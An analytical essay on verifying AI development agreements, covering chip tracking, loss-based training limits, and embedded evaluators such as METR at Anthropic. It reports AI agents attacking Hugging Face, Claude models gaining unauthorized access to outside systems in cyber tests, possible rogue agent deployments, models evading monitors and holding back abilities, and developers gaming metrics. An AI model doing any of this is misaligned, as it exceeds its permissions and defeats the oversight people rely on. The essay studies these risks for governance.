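*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available verification methods. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The simplest method it describes is a chip register. Owners declare their chips, inspectors visit and count them, and cameras then monitor for removals. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to keep the register up to date.

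Inspections show that the declared chips exist and have stayed where they are, but not that the register is complete, because smugglers may have diverted some chips before anyone counted them. Scher and Thiergart still prefer following chips to searching for secret data centers, since many small sites can work together as one large one. Inspections could begin immediately if owners let inspectors in.

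A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 600 kilometers away if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. However, anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs chips that better resist tampering.

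Enforcing a limit on training starts with knowing where the chips are. The next step is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Each data center logs what its chips did, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the owner must show that the unconfirmed hours of chip use are too few for a forbidden training run.

The lower the limit on computation, the more of a company's computing inspectors must confirm. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the company can leave almost a third of its computing unexplained without raising the possibility of a violation, compared with only 0.3 percent if the limit is 10²⁴.

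The lower figure comes from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban larger training runs and require monitoring of clusters as small as a few dozen modern chips. The limit is low because it is meant to stop progress well short of superintelligence, but a limit this low leaves inspectors almost no room for error.

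As developers train models more efficiently, pressure grows to lower compute limits. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and often far fewer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The act also counts later stages of training, so it may still cover some of these models. But a regulator that verified every chip and log entry could still miss some of the world's most capable systems because they fall below the threshold.

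### Re-running part of the record

Inspectors need more than a count of operations to learn what a training run did. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and a developer can save the weights at intervals, along with the code and data used in between. The developer also computes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a file's contents without revealing them, and gives it to the inspectors at the time. If the developer later alters the file, it will no longer match the string.

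An inspector can then choose a segment at random, start from the weights saved at its beginning, repeat the training steps and check whether the result matches the weights saved at its end. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to allow a small margin. A match shows that the declared code and data would have produced the declared change in the weights.

Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 20 of them. If the inspector re-runs 50 segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 65 percent. If the inspector re-runs 100, it is about 88 percent. In the two-developer game, where cheating was worth 4, a penalty of about 6.2 would be enough to deter it with 50 segments re-run, and about 4.5 with 100. But if only one segment is false, re-running 50 has a 5 percent chance of finding it, and the penalty must be 80.

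The cost grows with the share of training that inspectors re-run. Re-running a twentieth of a training run that used $500 million of computing would use about $25 million more. Inspectors also need a neutral place to do this, because the developer won't want its weights and data on the inspector's computers, and the inspector won't trust results produced on the developer's. Scher and Thiergart propose a data center that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

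The record also wouldn't show a second training run on other chips, so re-running is only as reliable as the chip register. Scher and Thiergart looked for simpler ways to tell what chips are doing. Power consumption gives some indication, but a government could probably disguise it. They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

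### Checking secrets without reading them

Confidential computing uses chip features to hide a computation even from the computer's owner. The chip then signs a statement of which code it ran. Harack and colleagues build a scheme around confidential computing to ease the conflict between transparency and security.

During training, the developer's hardware produces commitments to the code, data and weights. The developer later sends the encrypted files to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. The inspector also sends tests there, which are kept secret so that the developer can't prepare for them. The data center confirms that the files match the earlier commitments, runs the tests and releases only the results. The inspector learns whether the developer kept the rules without seeing its methods.

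The two sides still have to trust the chips. Some leading chips already support confidential computing, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that its protections could withstand a well-funded government with physical access to the chips. It is also impossible to examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Harack and colleagues therefore also propose putting separate devices in the network equipment to record commitments to all the traffic passing through it. Such a device doesn't need to be as fast as an AI chip. The two sides could build it together in an older type of factory and test it as thoroughly as they liked. They would still need to inspect the data center for connections that bypass the device.

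### Proofs about tests

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation on secret data gave a particular result, without relying on a trusted chip. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues used such proofs to show that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on a public set of questions.

This is difficult because it takes a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) cut the time to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model to under 15 minutes, but a safety test of an AI agent can involve thousands of runs. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 runs would take over 100 days on one machine, and frontier models are probably much larger.

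Even an instant proof would establish less than it seems to. Suppose a developer proves that its model got a low score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The proof covers the model, the questions and the score. A regulator who concludes that the company's technology is safe to release must also believe that

- customers will use this model and not a different one;
- the test measures the danger that matters;
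- neither the developer nor the model held back its ability;
- the tools and instructions that users add won't make it much more capable;
- the people who wrote the test didn't give away the answers or spoil it in some other way.

If each of these five conditions is 95 percent likely to hold, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 77 percent. Better cryptography can't raise that figure. With every method in this field, outsiders can prove a few things and have to take many more on trust.

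Further checks can make that area smaller. For instance, a commitment to the tested weights lets an inspector confirm that the developer is using the same weights to serve customers. It is harder to establish whether the test measures the right thing. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI is immature, and that important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve every problem of security and authenticity.

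Brundage uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how hard it can be to check even a narrow technology. The company's diesel cars ran cleanly in the laboratory because their software detected the official test. The instruments measured the exhaust correctly, and the regulators' only mistake was to assume that the cars would run the same way on the road.

### Asking the people who know

Employees can fill some of these gaps because they may know whether a training record is complete, whether auditors got the right model, or why the company started a project. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up such programs comparatively quickly, but that testimony is too unreliable, and the security problems too serious, for an agreement to rely on it alone.

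Brundage would add a worldwide system of rewards, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's bounties for reports of financial fraud. Someone who revealed a hidden data center, or revealed that a lab had shown auditors a specially chosen model, would be paid enough to justify the risk. The organizers would have to avoid rewarding people for leaking dangerous technology or for committing violations in order to report them.

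The deterrent effect of whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people have to know about a violation. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With five employees, it is only 10 percent. The 64 percent figure is probably too high, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions aren't independent. The chance of a report may also fall over time as AI systems take over more of a company's research and fewer people need to know what the company is doing.

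### How long it would take

Lead times matter because an agreement signed next year can use only the methods that exist by then. The two surveys give rough estimates.

| Method | Time needed | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | None, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Verification devices outside the chip | Several months at best | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
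| New features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Verified rules for data-center computing | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months is for building and installing simple devices. Harack and colleagues concede that many questions remain about what covering whole data centers with them would take. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic overall. They say the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

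All these periods start when somebody commits the money and people. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate, a project that began when their survey appeared in November 2024 could have had a tested secure processor by November 2026. Harack and colleagues point out that states may also have to accept slower computing, a delayed start or some loss of security in return for greater certainty.

Brundage argues for high-profile trials to speed up work on verification. The model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments worked. Companies could similarly test verification tools on a modest commitment before their governments rely on those tools for an ambitious one.

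### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 uses a number that outsiders could verify. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their models, and eventually limit them, by how well they predict.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a passage is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.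 A better model has lower loss and perplexity.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the proposal's central passage. In it, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is close to 2. He says he doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and that current ways of auditing AI are likely to work less well by then. Passing the first limit might require a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and further limits would follow.

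A limit on a model's loss has advantages over a limit on computing power. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a better model with the same chips, but the improvement would show up in the loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason. Once the parties have agreed on a text, anyone with access to the model can calculate its loss on that text, or a neutral data center can do it without revealing the weights.

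The parties would first have to make their loss figures comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 126. If one company's software divides the passage into 140 tokens and the other's into 180, the average loss per token is 0.90 for the first and 0.70 for the second, which would already be at the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. OpenAI researchers quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they seem to be right, since dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve most of the problem.

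### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal for Anthropic but described three weaknesses of using loss as the basis for a limit. One is that loss does not measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese website, lists some of the figures. The index in the last column is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

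| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Caputo (2025) gave a similar warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. OpenAI's figures largely support this up to late 2025. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. But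 it has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would therefore have had very little effect in the first period and might have a large one now, and nobody knows how long this will last.

Kaplan also objects that the number is easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, he thinks a developer could change its training to make the loss worse at almost no cost, while keeping the model just as capable. Companies usually manipulate test scores to make their models look better. A limit gives them a reason to make a capable model look weak, which is much easier than making a weak one look capable. A low loss is hard evidence that a model predicts well, but a company that reports a high loss could still have a model that predicts better.

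Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could manipulate perplexity, for instance by making a model predict some trivial feature of text badly. They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had obscured. They expect auditors to catch the blatant cases. In others it may be unclear whether the developer cheated, because a company can have good reasons to change what it trains a model to predict. Davidmanheim grants that deliberate manipulation would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate.

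The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of the simulated tasks used in this training, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a developer could make its models more dangerous by complying with the limit.

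Developers would also keep learning while they waited. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they could use the time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that nobody has used yet. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could advance very quickly. This is a form of the power shift problem. In the two-developer game, if the overhang raises the value of secretly winning the race from 10 to 20 and inspectors find half of all violations, the penalty needed to deter violations rises from 8 to 28.

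Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but the plan in Pachocki's post doesn't include one. They think extending an imperfect standard that companies really follow would be easier than creating one. They would prefer a standard that also restricted research into better training methods, but such a restriction is among the hardest commitments to check.

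Anthropic had reason to dislike a measure that might make its models look closer to the limit. That doesn't make Kaplan's argument wrong, and the loss figures that support it for OpenAI's models came from OpenAI. But the capability scores came from Anthropic, so a skeptical rival would want to recalculate them.

### Better measures that are harder to check

Kaplan suggests tracking three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much closer than loss to what people fear, but harder to verify. A measure of overall capability depends on which tests it includes and on whether the model performs as well as it can. A test of how well models evade monitoring may miss the ones that are best at it, since they may also be the best at concealing that ability.

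Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for AI's share of the company's research, oversight of its AI agents, and the company's use of computing power. It says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. But the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show how little of the supporting evidence outsiders may see.

A week after Pachocki's article, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would be even harder to quantify. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but there is no agreed scale for measuring either.

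Chip counts are fairly easy to verify but are becoming a worse guide to capability. Loss tracks capability better, but a developer can distort it. The effect of AI on research is close to the main concern, but outsiders can hardly measure it. Negotiators could use the simpler numbers as triggers for closer examination. A developer that reached a certain loss, or used a certain amount of computing power, would have to let outsiders test the finished model before using it for further research. A developer could still try to avoid the triggers, but it would have to distort several unrelated measures at once, and its own engineers would probably notice.

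## Who makes auditors and regulators report truthfully?

An outsider who examines a model closely reads confidential material and reports the findings to everyone else. A developer's rivals then have to trust the examiner instead of the developer. This helps only if the examiner has less reason to mislead them than the developer does, which is not true of many auditors, because the company they audit chooses and pays them.

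### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, heard that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

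With the board's cooperation, the researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, large enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency then repeated a random sample of the readings in unannounced visits, and auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20 percent. In the second year, their pay also depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

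Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. The new arrangement cut false reports by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

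The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. The board keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

A rough calculation suggests that the old safeguards failed because almost nobody was looking for violations, and that the penalty was probably large enough. An audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, each paying about 24,000 rupees. Suppose an auditor who reports a violation loses that client, while one caught lying loses its certification and all 15 clients. Lying is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 15, or about 7 percent. A 20 percent chance of a re-check is well above that.

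Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The re-checks also had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in AI. A second agency can put its own instrument in the same chimney and compare the readings. If an evaluator judges that the risk from a developer's models is low, a second evaluator can repeat some of the tests but may honestly weigh the same evidence differently.

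### Amodei's plan for outsiders inside the company

Amodei's September essay proposed placing the auditor inside the company. He wanted the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

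Outsiders can't see the training runs and internal research that a promise to slow down would cover, so Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making such a promise verifiable. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or has commercial value, so it gives a few outsiders deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions.

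The plan has three steps. First, Anthropic unilaterally committed itself to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. Only Anthropic's own commitment took effect with the essay, and Amodei accepts that some of the other steps may be much harder to achieve.

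Letting outside evaluators in is a better signal of restraint than delaying training. A company that means to keep its promises risks little by this except exposing its secrets. One that plans to break its promises would have to hide the violation from evaluators in its own offices, or remove them and explain why. But the signal is weaker if the evaluators have limited access or can't publish freely.

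### Who controls what the evaluator publishes

The terms varied a good deal during 2026, even for the same evaluator.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could remove or stop | What they could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March | Top internal models, their raw reasoning, and confidential data | Its own confidential details; it could also withdraw unannounced | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
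| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any passage, or the whole review | That Anthropic had these powers and removed nothing |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information | That redactions existed and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Information in narrow categories set in advance | That redactions existed and whether METR thinks them justified |
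| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November | Material within each one's agreed scope | Confidential information; it can also request a delay | Findings that they publish independently |

A veto is the most powerful of these rights. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have blocked their review for METR but made no redactions. Since the review was quite critical, this is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism, though readers never see a review that a company has blocked, which weakens this evidence.

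Anthropic gave up its veto over what its embedded team of six publishes. InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian news site, reports that the company can require redactions only in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

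In the exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no veto over the public report either, but each could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings, readers would have seen the same report on four companies. A company with bad news can therefore conceal it by leaving silently, as Dye's theory describes, because readers can't tell it apart from a company that never took part.

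METR also admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

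OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, publish independently, and OpenAI can request a delay but not impose one, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A long delay could be nearly as effective as a veto, because AI companies replace their models every few months and a warning about a model is of little use once a newer one has taken its place. Independent work is already slow without such delays. For example, METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier.

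Having four assessors may not provide the cross-checking that made the Gujarat audits more honest. If each covers a different subject, none can catch another's mistake. OpenAI could let two of them examine the same question separately and publish both answers. An advantage of having METR at both companies is that one team can apply the same standard to two rivals, but an error or bias at METR would affect what the public believes about both.

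### What access changed

Outside reviewers found flaws in Anthropic's account of its risks before any of them had a company laptop. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

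Preparing to share records with an outside reader can expose mistakes. In July, Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. As far as anyone can tell, the July statement was sincere, but it was incomplete. Working with outside partners can also create problems, since all four incidents happened in tests that were built by the same partner and mistakenly connected to the internet.

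A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and METR reports that this revealed several new vulnerabilities. METR concluded from its exercise with the four companies that their internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but did not yet have the means to make them highly robust. An outsider with access only to released products could not have reached this conclusion.

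The October review tested a more important claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm rather than because its safeguards or alignment training were reliable. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

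The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is selective disclosure, whatever the motive. Readers learned of the difference only because somebody outside the company had read both versions.

The November assessment revealed a similar gap. In August, Anthropic's public report had said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read in the private version that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly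 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it wasn't false. But readers could hardly have told from it that the company thought it might already have passed the threshold. Whether that omission counts as misrepresentation depends on whether Anthropic made it to gain an advantage, which the private document can't show. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

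### A conclusion without its evidence

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The team studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

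Readers can examine only part of the basis for this. METR was able to publish an analysis of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though estimates under other reasonable assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Access to unreleased models clearly mattered even for this analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could have reflected a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to believe.

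Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets that would help rivals. According to Brinsa, METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it and warned that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

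Suppose an evaluator makes ten findings about a developer, five reassuring and five worrying, and the developer removes four of the worrying ones. If the report doesn't mention the removals, readers see five reassuring findings and one worrying one and conclude that things are going well. If the evaluator can say that four relevant findings are missing, a suspicious reader will correctly assume that all four are worrying, so the developer gains nothing by removing them.

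Disclosing a redaction limits selective disclosure because the developer can no longer pretend that the evidence doesn't exist. The evaluator has seen it and can say so.

Readers can't learn from the notice what the missing findings were. Suppose another developer's evaluator makes seven reassuring findings and three worrying ones, and the developer removes two of each because they would reveal how it trains its models. Readers again see five reassuring findings, one worrying one and a notice that four are missing. The suspicious reader judges this developer too harshly. Developers with valuable secrets will accept some undeserved suspicion, so a developer that removes findings because they are worrying can pass for one that is protecting its secrets.

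An evaluator can narrow the gap by publishing a conclusion that takes all ten findings into account, as METR did, and by saying whether it thinks the redactions are justified. METR also published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. For readers who can't see the findings, the conclusion is a statement by an interested party rather than hard evidence, and its value depends on the evaluator's competence and on what the evaluator would lose by misleading them.

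The same applies to deciding which redactions deserve a notice. In the exercise with the four companies, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The companies also removed several interesting supporting details that METR did not mention. An automatic count of every removed passage would depend less on the evaluator's judgment, but it would mix trivial deletions with serious ones.

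The embedded team's newer terms should help, because Anthropic can no longer remove information merely for being non-public. It isn't clear how much of the November evidence these terms would have protected from removal, since facts about how Anthropic speeds up its research, the facts a rival would most like to have, might still fall into a protected category. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making anything public, much as re-checks were used in Gujarat to test the auditors' numbers.

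### Can METR check Anthropic at all?

Within days of Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argued that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges found presenting METR as a meaningful check so suspicious that the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

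The case against METR's independence starts from its own disclosures. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

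METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies do give it access and free tokens for using their models. The access matters more, because an evaluator without access to the leading companies has little to publish. A company can therefore punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, just as a plant could dismiss its auditor. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That last requirement is in tension with METR's admission that its work relies on strong relationships with companies.

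Accenture, a consulting firm and another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a plainer conflict of interest. It announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to large businesses, so it benefits if those models look safe, even if its evaluators are conscientious.

METR's record since September offers a partial reply to Gyges. It told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, that the company had probably understated its acceleration, and that the company had removed most of the best evidence. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would have said none of this. But METR's reviews in May, October and November all criticized Anthropic's evidence and then agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would have agreed each time if the risk really was low, but a reviewer unwilling to cause a crisis might have done so too, and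 these reviews can't show which kind METR is. A better test will be whether METR says so when it thinks the risk is high.

The objection about staff is partly out of date. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so money is probably not the main constraint. Six people with employee-like access can also learn much more than six people reading a document, but they still face a company of thousands whose research is speeding up. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are particularly valuable here because another evaluator can run them again and get a comparable number.

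Gyges is right that METR has little authority over Anthropic. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR during the November assessment, and METR can't fine the company or stop a training run. METR once clarified that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Its power comes from publishing and from the embarrassment Anthropic would face if it expelled METR. These pressures may be enough while the public and investors care about safety, but like other penalties they would weaken as a decisive advance approached.

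Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full evidence behind METR's report. A subpoena can override a right to redact, but it gives the evidence to people with interests of their own.

### Regulators have interests too

The pollution control board in Gujarat believed that most audits were inaccurate, so it reviewed them only as a formality. This gave auditors little reason to improve. Industry sued to have the audit requirement thrown out, arguing that the board never followed up on the reports. The board wasn't corrupt in this account, and it penalized plants surprisingly often when it had evidence against them. But it contributed to the false reports by not reading them carefully.

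In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulatory capture happens because companies have more at stake in the rules than any individual voter does, so they work harder to shape them. Capture can also happen without bribes or lobbying. The bank supervisors whom Amodei gives as a precedent worked closely with the banks they examined. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a former banker, to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

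Regulators with different incentives can apply the same rules very differently. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) showed this by comparing federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining the same American banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The paper attributed the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to smaller resources. It found no support for the popular explanation that supervisors are lenient with banks because they hope to work for them later. A government that regards its AI companies as national champions may be lenient for much the same reason as the states. Rotating examiners, as American bank supervision does and as the Gujarat experiment did by lot, at least makes the leniency visible.

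An agency that lacks the expertise to interpret a developer's evidence has to rely on the developer to explain it, which makes capture more likely. Hiring outside evaluators helps, but then the agency must judge whether they are any good.

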